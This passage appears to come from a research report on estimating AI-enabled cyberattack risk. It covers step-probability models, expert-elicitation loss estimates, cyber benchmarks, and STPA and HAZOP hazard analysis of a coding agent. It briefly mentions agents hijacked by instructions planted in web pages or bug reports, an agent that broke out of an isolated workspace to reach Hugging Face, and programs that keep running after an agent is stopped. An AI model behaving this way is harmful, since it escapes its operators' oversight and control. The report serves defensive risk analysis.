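| Tool access rises to T4 | A password makes the first step unnecessary | 50 × 0.8⁴ × 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Latency falls to L2 | Only a 10% chance of finishing in time | 50 × 0.8⁵ × 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Intent rises to I4 | A state picks ten hospitals | 10 × 0.8⁵ × 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Hardening rises to H3 | Each step succeeds 60% of the time | 50 × 0.6⁵ × 0.6 | 2.3 |

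Better defences have a large effect here because they make all five steps harder. In practice, the drivers' effects are harder to separate. State hackers may make fewer attempts but persist for longer with each one. Latency can also affect the chance that a step succeeds. If two independent ways into the network have a 50% and a 40% chance of success, an agent with time to try both has a 70% chance of getting in, while an agent with time for only one has at most a 50% chance.

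### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

If an attack needs five independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the attack succeeds 77% of the time, so a modest improvement at every step can more than double the overall success rate.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps is reliable only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of the hospitals are careless and half careful, and each step succeeds 95% of the time at a careless hospital and 65% at a careful one. The average for each step is 80%, but the whole attack succeeds 77% of the time at careless hospitals and 12% at careful ones, or 44% overall. Multiplying the averages gives 33%, which is too low because a gang that passes the first step is probably in a careless hospital. Separating H2 targets from H3 targets before multiplying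 removes some of this error.

Dependence between steps can also lower the attacker's chances, because each step may leave traces that alert the hospital's staff and make the next step harder. If the chance of success falls from 80% at the first step to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% at the later ones, the whole attack succeeds only about 7% of the time.

If an analyst doesn't know how five steps are related, and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the same attempts succeed at every step, and 0% if each step stops a different fifth of the attempts. MATRA's rule of taking the lowest rating across objectives corresponds to the upper limit, so it tends to overstate the chance of completing several objectives. Its rule of taking the highest rating among alternative routes has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the extra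 chance that the other routes provide. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the risk from several moderate routes.

The remedy is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. If sᵢ means that step i succeeds, then:

P(all steps succeed) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula is always correct, but the later estimates are hard to make because they depend on how the attack has gone so far.

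Repeated attempts raise the same problem. An agent can easily try again, and three independent attempts with a 33% chance each would give a 70% chance of at least one success. But attempts against the same target often depend on the same weakness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, describes 250 trials in which the model tried to exploit known flaws in Firefox without some of the browser's usual protections. The trials started from 50 different groups of crashes, yet nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, so the trials were far from independent. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the model could still exploit others.

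### SaferAI's estimates of financial loss

The SaferAI study by Murray and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to quantify AI misuse scenarios. It estimates annual loss by multiplying four risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

One model of ransomware attacks on small businesses without help from AI assumes that two preparatory steps are certain to succeed and that each of the other nine has a 50% to 90% chance. Multiplying those nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. If ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, losses total about $102 million a year.

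Several of these inputs are rough. Three ways of calculating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200 because they put most weight on how much work a ten-person group could do. The 350 figure already assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, so it depended on another factor in the same formula. The researchers also gave a low and a high estimate for each step. Multiplying all the low estimates gives a 0.1% chance of success, and multiplying the high ones gives 43%. Nine unrelated estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high, but many would be wrong in the same direction if the researchers misjudged small businesses' defences in general.

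To handle this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues represented each scenario as a Bayesian network. The chance of success at each step depends on success at the previous step and on how well the attacker's AI performs on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from the range an expert considers plausible and multiplies the values, producing a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. Each draw uses only one expert's estimates, so an expert's pessimism about every step carries through the calculation. Of the earlier steps, the model considers only the most recent. This simplification works if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones, but it ignores whether the attacker did so quietly or set off an alarm.

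The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts considered an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates in a second round.

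*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which experts estimated the chance that a criminal group succeeds at a single step, creating and installing malware. The experts started from a given 25% chance of success without AI. They raised it to 30–35% with the models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks, although they disagreed widely. If nothing else in the attack changed, the total loss would grow in the same proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 with the stronger one.

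Each expert in the larger study had to make 50 estimates for the small-business ransomware scenario alone, so human experts assessed the effect of AI only for that scenario. For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The team compared the two groups on the scenario that both had assessed. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than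 the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense because that AI could also solve all the easier ones. The humans made odd estimates too, and one put a factor at a third of its value without AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell for espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method. The estimates without AI included a small chance of very large losses, while the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left out such extremes, which lowered the average.

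More attacks, higher success rates and greater damage each contributed to the increases in some scenarios, but no single factor explained the increases in all of them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. Even the comparisons need care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on one model's estimates. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the scenario with the largest increase depends on deception. The team also left out defenders' reactions to the new attacks.

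### How far models have outrun the benchmarks

The study used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For late 2025, Murray and colleagues used best scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They also estimated the risk from an imagined AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both.

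On Cybench, a real model reached that level within months. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks it attempted, in all ten trials. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative about the most capable models. For steps that depend on Cybench, the study's estimates for the imagined AI are therefore a better guide to such a model than its estimates for the AI of 2025. Those estimates don't show how much further the risk might rise, because a model can't improve on a perfect score.

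Progress on BountyBench is harder to judge because Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database of results covers only ten agents. The 12.5% was for detecting unknown flaws, the hardest of the benchmark's three tasks. In *BountyBench* (2025), the best agents could already exploit 67.5% of the flaws when told about them and repair 90%. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and repairing security bugs, gives some idea of the current level, with a top score of 80% in November 2026. Nobody can convert that into a BountyBench score, but 12.5% is probably far out of date.

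An agent that scores high on single skills may still be unable to complete a whole attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists results for CyScenarioBench, in which a model must complete an attack from beginning to end. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. If the attacks had five independent steps, 36.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 82% on each step. Raising that rate to 95% would increase the success rate for the whole attack to 77%.

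Tests of whole attacks are therefore better inputs for a scenario than puzzle scores, because they include at least some of the dependence between steps. But the targets in these tests are usually weakly defended. Anthropic's system card concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small company networks by itself if they had poor security, little monitoring and slow responses. Those conditions match H1 and perhaps some H2 targets, so the finding is of little use for estimating the chance of success against H3 or H4 targets.

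### Multiplied and added scores

All of these loss estimates multiply their factors, so a single factor of zero makes the whole estimate zero. Guru and colleagues rejected multiplication for this reason when they designed Anthropic's risk score, which adds points for the actor, the AI's contribution and the impact. They give two examples of cases that multiplication would reduce to zero. In one, a beginner with no harmful intent accidentally produces a worm while experimenting with a coding agent. In the other, a criminal uses AI to build working malware, but investigators know of no victim yet.

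The table compares the two kinds of score, using invented points out of ten for each factor.

| Case | Actor | AI's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally creates a worm | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| Criminal with malware but no known victim | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Gang that locks a small shop's records | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | 15 |
| State saboteur whom the AI refuses to help | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 17 |

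Addition keeps the first two cases visible, but it also gives the saboteur who got no help from the AI the same score as the beginner with a worm. The score is meant to help investigators decide which accounts deserve attention, not to predict success, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed worm. A hospital deciding how much to spend on backups needs an estimate of its losses, so it should multiply instead.

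Multiplying gives the wrong result in the first two cases mainly because the zeros are misleading. The beginner means no harm, but someone else could find the worm and release it. The criminal has no known victim, but may soon have one. If the analyst entered the chance that *anyone* would use the program and the damage it *could* do, the product might be small or large, but it would not be zero.

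The example grid can mislead in the same way. If user intent sets the number of attempts, every combination at I1 appears safe, because a benign user makes none. But the booking service in the MATRA study had a benign user and the highest possible risk score, with the attempts coming from a customer. For combinations with a benign or reckless user, the analyst therefore has to count the outsiders who might try to hijack the agent. If there is no attacker, the analyst has to count how often the agent performs a task that could go badly wrong.

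## Finding scenarios in which no user intends harm

Of the 18 combinations that satisfy Rules A and B, ten have a benign or reckless user. An attack tree suits some of these, because an outsider might hijack the agent. But every attack tree starts from an attacker's goal, so it has no branch for an honest user whose agent deletes the wrong records. Even MATRA, which starts with what a business could lose, moves on to what an attacker would have to achieve.

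*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak with no attacker. A user adds a medical appointment to a calendar, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent's job is to resolve such clashes, so it reads the calendar, moves the meeting and emails the colleague involved. The email reveals that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, and the harm comes from how the agent combines them.

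Safety engineers knew about this kind of harm long before AI agents existed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, which happened to every rental car on the local ferries. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars. No part had broken and no one had tried to steal a car, so an analyst looking for either would have found nothing.

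### STPA, worked on a coding agent

Leveson and Thomas's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harms that no user intends. It treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give instructions to whatever they control, and accidents happen when those instructions fail to keep the system in a safe state.

Suppose a company runs an appointment website for clinics and uses a coding agent to maintain it. The agent writes changes for tasks a developer gives it. After a human reviewer approves a change, the agent installs it on the live servers. The agent holds the servers' passwords, the developer is honest, the company monitors its segmented network, and the agent's provider could close the account within a few days. The combination is therefore T4-L3-I1-H3. The company is also the target, so its reviewer counts as target hardening.

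The first step is to identify losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Here, patients could lose their appointments, or strangers could see their data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The company might name two hazards: the website loses or corrupts bookings, and someone without permission can read patient data.

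Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "the reviewer is tired", because naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Hazards should also be within the designers' control, so the hazards for a nuclear plant would include the release of radioactive material but not the wind.

In step 2, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, with instructions running downwards and feedback running upwards. The same information fits in a table.

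| Controller | Controls | Possible instructions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agent | Set a task; grant passwords; cancel passwords | The agent's summary of its work |
| Reviewer | Agent and website | Approve a change; reject it; restore the previous version | The agent's explanation, the changed code, test results, error alarms |
| Agent | Website | Deploy a change | Test results, messages from the servers |
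| AI provider | Agent | Suspend the account | Usage logs |

The table already shows a gap, because the developer can cancel passwords but receives no feedback about which ones still work. An entry means that a controller can give an instruction, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it.

In step 3, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways: a controller doesn't give it when it's needed, gives it when it's harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table has eight instructions, so the analyst has 32 questions to consider, although the questions about duration apply only to actions that last. Each answer has to include the circumstances that make the instruction unsafe, because approving a change, for example, isn't unsafe in itself.

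| Unsafe control action | Kind | Drivers it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer doesn't restore the old version while the new one is losing bookings | Not given | Target hardening |
| Reviewer approves a change that deletes real bookings | Given wrongly | Tool access, target hardening |
| Agent deploys a change before the reviewer has approved the final version | Mistimed | Tool access, target hardening |
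| Agent stops a deployment after updating half of the servers | Wrong duration | Tool access |
| Developer leaves the agent's passwords active for weeks after the task | Wrong duration | Tool access, and user intent if the developer knows the risk |
| Provider suspends the agent halfway through a change to the database | Mistimed | Oversight latency |

The last row contradicts the example grid's assumption that a shorter oversight latency is safer. If the agent has deleted the old bookings table but not yet written the new one, stopping it immediately leaves the website with no bookings. The provider could avoid this by letting the agent finish the current operation, but that would also give a hijacked agent more time. A better solution is for the company to keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

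Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but this guarantee covers only the instructions in the diagram. If the analyst had left the provider out of the diagram, nobody would have thought of the last row.

In step 4, the analyst works out why a controller might act unsafely and why a safe instruction might not have its intended effect. Many of the causes involve the controller's picture of whatever it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call the process model. If that picture is wrong, a careful controller can follow the correct procedure and still cause an accident.

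The first unsafe action in the table could happen as follows. The agent deploys a change at six in the evening, and the new version silently discards some bookings. The company's alarm counts error messages, and the new version produces none. The reviewer sees no alarm, concludes that the website is healthy and goes home. Clinics start calling the next morning. The cause is missing feedback, since the reviewer cannot see how many bookings the website has saved. An alarm that compares this number with a normal evening's would fix it.

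For the second unsafe action, suppose that the change includes a command to delete old test bookings. The agent's settings still point to the live database because a colleague used them for an urgent repair the day before. The agent tells the reviewer that the command deletes test data. The reviewer finds that the code matches this explanation and approves the change, and the agent deletes real appointments. The reviewer had a false picture of the system because it came from the agent, whose own information was wrong. The approval screen should get the name of the database directly from the server.

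In a third scenario, a safe instruction has no effect. The developer cancels the agent's password, but the agent is already logged in, and the servers don't check the password again until the next day.

All three scenarios are T4-L3-I1-H3, and would still be after the company had fixed them, because the grid has no place for missing feedback, a false picture of the system or an instruction that doesn't take effect. H3 means that the owner monitors the system. The company was doing so on the evening the bookings disappeared, but it was monitoring the wrong thing. The grid also handles delay awkwardly in the first scenario, which is mainly about a slow response. The person who responds slowly works for the target, so the oversight latency doesn't change.

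A team that worries mostly about its own agents could add a two-level driver for whether the person who can stop the agent gets information that hasn't passed through the agent. Two people could check this from the system's design, and it suggests a countermeasure, but it would double the size of the grid. Some evidence from outside AI supports paying this attention to feedback. A 2025 report listed by MIT used STPA to examine health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and identified unused or delayed feedback as one of seven underlying weaknesses.

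### HAZOP's guide words

STPA takes time, so a team may first want a quicker way to question a combination. One option is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a systematic examination of a process for problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. The team states what should happen in each part of the process, then uses a short list of guide words to imagine deviations. For a pipe that should carry 100 litres of water a minute, the team might use "more" to imagine a burst valve upstream and "other than" to imagine that the liquid isn't water.

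The same words work on the levels of a driver. This table applies four of them to the appointment website.

| Level | More | Less | Late | Other than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4: holds credentials | The password also opens the backups | The agent loses access halfway through an update | The developer cancels the password a month after the task | The password is for the live database, not the test copy |
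| L3: provider can stop the agent within days | A public holiday makes the response even slower | The provider stops the agent at once, in the middle of an update | The provider's warning arrives after the damage | The provider suspends the wrong agent |
| I1: benign user | The developer asks for every bug to be fixed overnight | The developer leaves out half of the instructions | The developer cancels the task after deployment has begun | The agent follows instructions from a web page |
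| H3: segmented and monitored | There are so many alarms that the reviewer ignores them | The monitoring leaves out the bookings database | The alarm sounds the next morning | The alarm counts errors, not lost bookings |

This took 16 questions. Applying the four words to all 16 levels in the example grid would take 64 questions, fewer than the 96 judgements in the consistency check. Several cells match causes found with STPA. The "other than" cell for user intent describes a hijacking, which the team reached without starting from an attacker.

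The guide words are weaker at explaining how a deviation happens. They can help a team notice that the alarm counts errors rather than lost bookings, but someone still has to work out who relies on the alarm and what that person would do. The team also considers one deviation at a time, but the deletion of real appointments needed both a wrong setting and a misleading explanation.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and isn't designed for adversaries. This objection is reasonable for loss of control over advanced AI, but it matters less for an agent with a narrow job, particularly if the team has already written down Kaplan's S₀, the scenario in which everything goes as planned.

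### STPA-Sec and deliberate attacks

STPA-Sec extends STPA to security. Leveson and Thomas explain that the first three steps stay the same. In the fourth, the analyst also asks how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read each instruction and each piece of feedback.

In the appointment website example, this turns accident scenarios into attack scenarios with little extra work. The reviewer could miss the lost bookings because the alarm measures the wrong thing or because an intruder has blocked it. The agent's explanation could be wrong because of an old setting or because a hijacker planted instructions in a bug report. Getting the database's name directly from the server helps in both cases, unless the intruder also controls the server. A company may find it easier to justify spending on protection against a rare attack when the same measure also prevents ordinary mistakes.

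The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) describes STPA-Sec as "thinking like the defender", in contrast to red teaming, where testers play the attacker. SEI's research found that red teaming of generative AI focuses too narrowly on the model instead of the whole system, and often has no connection to real-world harm. STPA-Sec avoids both problems because it starts from losses and includes everyone in the diagram. However, it doesn't show which adversaries have the skill or motive to block an alarm, or in what order they would act. Attack trees and ATT&CK are better for that.

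### What applications to advanced AI have found

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method identified causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

The application closest to the appointment website is by Carlucci and colleagues, who studied a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They modelled a generic company from public documents. The controllers in their diagram are the agent, the software engineer who uses it, and a safety and security team. From seven instructions they derived 22 unsafe actions, such as the safety team shutting down the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

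A language model then suggested causes for each unsafe action, and the researchers checked them. This gave about 250 scenarios, too many to be useful for such a simple diagram, so a second copy of the model sorted them into general types. The published list has 35:

| Where the problem lies | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision | 10 | An engineer stops checking the agent's work because it has been good so far |
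| Feedback to the controller | 9 | The warning is lost among routine messages |
| The path of the instruction | 7 | The shutdown command goes to the wrong copy of the agent |
| The thing under control | 9 | Programs that the agent started keep running after it stops |

Only a few of these types, mainly those about delay, correspond closely to one of the four drivers. Most of the types explain how a safeguard fails, so the grid isn't missing 30 drivers. But a high level of hardening or a short latency only describes how a system should work, and the list gives many reasons why it might not.

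Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, a method for finding harm that builds up from normal variation when nothing has failed. They describe how a company's controls could weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is sensible, but each reduces safety. In the example grid, a company could slide from H3 to H2 this way without anyone deciding to make that change. An analyst who assigned the level in January should therefore check it again later in the year.

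A third method, STECA, checks whether a written plan for a system is complete. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to companies' published safety frameworks and related documents. They found that the documents described someone with the authority to expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as possible hazards for companies to check against their own systems, and none of the findings shows that a hazard exists at a real company.

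Doshi and colleagues used the early steps of STPA to write rules for the calendar agent. They listed what each affected person values, such as privacy, and turned each value into a possible loss. They then derived two requirements. Emails must not include private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees when an event changes.

Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing this with software outside the agent that checks each tool use before it happens. The software would block private data from going into an email, require a message after each change to an event, allow routine messages, and ask the user only about unclear or high-stakes cases. It would not ask the user to confirm every email, because people who see too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

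Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that tries every sequence of actions up to a certain length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than a low error rate, but it applies only to the model, and they hadn't yet built the software for real agents. The rules also depend on correct labels, so they would allow a leak if a calendar program labeled a medical appointment as public.

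In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give analysts prompts for finding causes specific to AI in each part of a control loop. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. Their work covers a single simple loop and leaves out systems with several agents and AI that modifies itself. A company whose agents give tasks to one another would therefore need a more complicated diagram, and the paper would help less with it.

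### Labour, probabilities and the diagram

STPA's most obvious drawback is how much work it takes. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to three AI systems. For one that calculates insulin doses, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For image generators, the same author did eight interviews and ran a workshop with 15 people. Much of this time went into learning how the systems worked, which a company's own staff would already partly know.

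Language models can do some of this work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates a blank entry for each pairing of an instruction with one of the four kinds of unsafe action. A model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, and a person still has to read them all. Tetteh and colleagues warn that without safeguards, such tools may cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test.

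Step 4 is particularly open-ended because it has no obvious point at which to stop looking for causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. Carlucci and colleagues followed an earlier version, which may be one reason they ended up with 250 scenarios.

STPA also gives no probabilities, which Leveson and Thomas regard as a strength. They argue that software and people don't fail at random in the way probability calculations assume, and that a worst-case analysis shouldn't leave out an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that Leveson goes further and considers the probability unknowable.

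That is too strong for many practical decisions. A company with money for one improvement has to choose between a better alarm and a better approval screen. STPA lets it rank scenarios by how severe their losses are, but both scenarios here lead to lost appointments. The company's own records can help. If four of its last 500 deployments lost bookings, the hazard's rate is roughly 0.8%, and investigating those four may show which cause is more common. The company has no such records for a new agent or for a disaster that has never happened.

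The last difficulty is that the results depend on the diagram. Small errors matter little. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who mistakes an instruction for feedback will usually still find the same problem when searching for causes. Leaving out a controller or a connection is more serious. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, although others can at least inspect each analyst's choices.

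Agents make this worse because they can create connections that aren't in the diagram. The agent that intruded on Hugging Face started in an isolated workspace, and a diagram of the intended system would have shown no path from that workspace to Hugging Face. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that a more detailed model increases the risk that people will mistake passing the analysis for being safe. An analyst can reduce this risk by also asking, for each barrier in the diagram, what the agent could reach if that barrier failed.

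### Before or after the driver grid

A company that is designing its own agent should use STPA first, because it knows who will give instructions to whom and can still change the design. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analysis is particularly effective this early. The diagram can also improve the grid that follows. For example, the company running the appointment website would learn that independent feedback matters more to it than whether a user is a criminal or directed by a state, and could choose its drivers accordingly.

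An AI provider or a regulator, by contrast, has to consider thousands of organisations that use agents, and it can't draw a diagram for each. It should start with the grid, choose a working set of combinations, and apply STPA to a typical system for each one that has a benign or reckless user. HAZOP's guide words can help it decide which of these combinations are worth analysing.

Analysts can also use STPA to check a finished threat model. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a threat involving several AI agents, proposes five safeguards, and then uses an STPA table to match each safeguard to a constraint on a particular controller. This matching can reveal constraints that have no safeguard, as well as safeguards that may be unnecessary because they match no constraint.

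For a criminal who runs an agent on his own computer (T3-L4-I3-H2), the analyst should work out the attack steps first and then apply STPA. The defender can't give the criminal's agent any instructions, so a diagram of the criminal's side would be nearly empty. But the hospital under attack has its own controllers and feedback. Once the analyst knows from the attack steps that the criminal must reach the backups, STPA can help the hospital find out why the person who could disconnect the backups might not do so in time.

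## Comparing the time an attack takes with the time oversight takes

Whether someone disconnects the hospital's backups in time depends on both how quickly that person acts and how long the attack takes. The earlier estimate for T3-L3-I3-H2 assumed a 60% chance that the gang would finish before the AI provider closed its account. To calculate that chance, an analyst has to compare the length of the attack with the provider's response time, and the two depend on different drivers. Oversight latency covers how quickly the provider and other outsiders respond. Target hardening affects both how long the attack takes and how soon the hospital's own staff can stop it.

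### Schwartau's rule

In 1999 the security specialist Winn Schwartau proposed measuring security in units of time. His rule is that a system is secure if:

P > D + R

P is protection time, or how long the defences delay an attacker. D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react. Banks rate their vaults similarly, by how long a cutting torch needs to get through the wall.

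Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop whose window breaks at the first blow, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the thieves expect the police in two minutes, which gives them 121 seconds to steal. He recommends setting P to zero for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their defences will hold. The exposure time is then D + R, and the owner has to ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

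Reaction includes notifying someone, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. Schwartau allows two, five and two minutes for these steps, but says that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives an aviation example of slow reaction. In 2014 a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and told ground control, which made detection easy. The plane still landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss military escort, because the air force didn't start work until eight.

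Setting P to zero is a cautious way to test an alarm system, but it leaves out the main effect of a fast agent, which is to shorten P. An analyst who wants to know how much difference an agent makes therefore needs at least a rough estimate of P.

### Detection that comes too late

Sandia, a US government laboratory, developed a more detailed version of this comparison to protect nuclear sites. The method, called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), calculates the chance that guards will reach an intruder before the intruder reaches the target. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presents it as simple enough for a programmable calculator.

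In *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, Sasser (1978) works through an example of sabotage. The intruder climbs a fence, crosses a yard, breaks through an outer door, walks down a hallway and breaks through an inner door. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and an alarm has a 90% chance of reaching them.

| Sensor | Chance that it works and the alarm reaches the guards | Time the intruder still needs | Chance that the guards then arrive in time |
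|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in the yard | 27% | 7.6 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| Outer door | 87% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Inner door | 87% | 0.1 minutes | 0% |

The overall chance of interruption is 0.27 + (0.73 × 0.87 × 0.13), or about 35%. The door sensors are far more reliable than the camera, but they add little to this chance because they go off too late. If the guards needed only three minutes, they could usually respond to the outer door alarm in time, and the chance of interruption would rise to about 88%. Improving the camera's detection rate from 30% to 80% instead would raise the chance of interruption to 75%, and a barrier that slowed the intruder in the hallway by about two minutes would raise it from 35% to nearly 90%.

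The three minutes before the intruder reaches the camera don't affect the result. Similarly, a gang's agent might study the hospital from public sources for a day without giving the hospital any more time to respond. The agent's provider might notice that activity, however, so one overseer can have more time to respond than another.

EASI covers one path at a time. Sasser points out that it doesn't tell the analyst which paths to examine, so the analyst still needs a working set of scenarios.

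### From 20 hours to four

Suppose an attack takes a skilled human 20 hours, and defenders take ten hours on average to detect it and respond. The simplest assumption is that response times are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of someone stopping the attack in the next hour is always the same, however long it has been running. If T is the length of the attack, m is the average time for detection and response, and the clock starts with the attack, then:

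P(interruption) = 1 − e^(−T/m)

For the human attacker, this gives 1 − e^(−20/10), or 86%. If an agent completes the same attack in four hours, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−4/10), or 33%, although no defence has changed.

| Average time to detect and respond | 20-hour attack | 4-hour attack | 30-minute attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| 2 hours | Nearly 100% | 86% | 22% |
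| 10 hours | 86% | 33% | 5% |
| 3 days | 24% | 5% | Under 1% |

The chance of interruption depends only on the ratio of T to m. An attack five times faster therefore needs a response five times faster, in this case two hours, to bring the chance back to 86%. The defenders could also make the agent's attack take 20 hours again, for example by dividing the network into more segments, or they could do some of both by making the attack last eight hours and responding in four. If nobody can see the first two hours of the four-hour attack, the chance of interruption falls from 33% to 18%, so earlier detection also helps.

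The table also shows a weakness in the example grid. Average latencies of ten hours and three days both fall in L3, but they give very different chances of stopping a 20-hour attack. A team should estimate how long the attacks it worries about would take before it sets the boundaries between latency levels.

The exponential assumption affects the results considerably. If detection and response always took exactly ten hours in total, defenders would stop every 20-hour attack and no four-hour attack. If detection and response were separate, exponentially distributed stages averaging five hours each, defenders would stop 91% of 20-hour attacks and 19% of four-hour attacks. The single exponential gives defenders better odds against fast attacks than either alternative because it allows for a few very quick responses.

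Real detection times seem to vary even more than an exponential distribution would suggest. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 malware and hacking incidents with exact detection times in a public database that runs to 2016. Detection took 198 days on average, but defenders detected 23% of the attacks within 20 days. With an exponential distribution and the same average, they would have detected 10% in that time. These 150 cases came from 1,795 incidents, and only five had an exact time for the theft of data, so the researchers consider the available timing data insufficient.

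### Whether agents are that fast

The 20-hour attack has a real counterpart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of its ten attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

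Even the time a human takes to carry out the attack is uncertain. AISI put it at 14 hours in a research paper on the same network, and using that figure instead of 20 hours would lower the chance of interrupting a human from 86% to 75%.

The four-hour figure is an assumption. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, and that newer models have exceeded that trend. Task length here is the time a person would need, so the trend indicates which attacks an agent can finish but not how quickly. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, used AISI's April results to calculate that an experienced human would be at least as quick as the best model, once failed attempts were included. The later version succeeds more often, which weakens that argument, and an attacker can also run several attempts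 at once.

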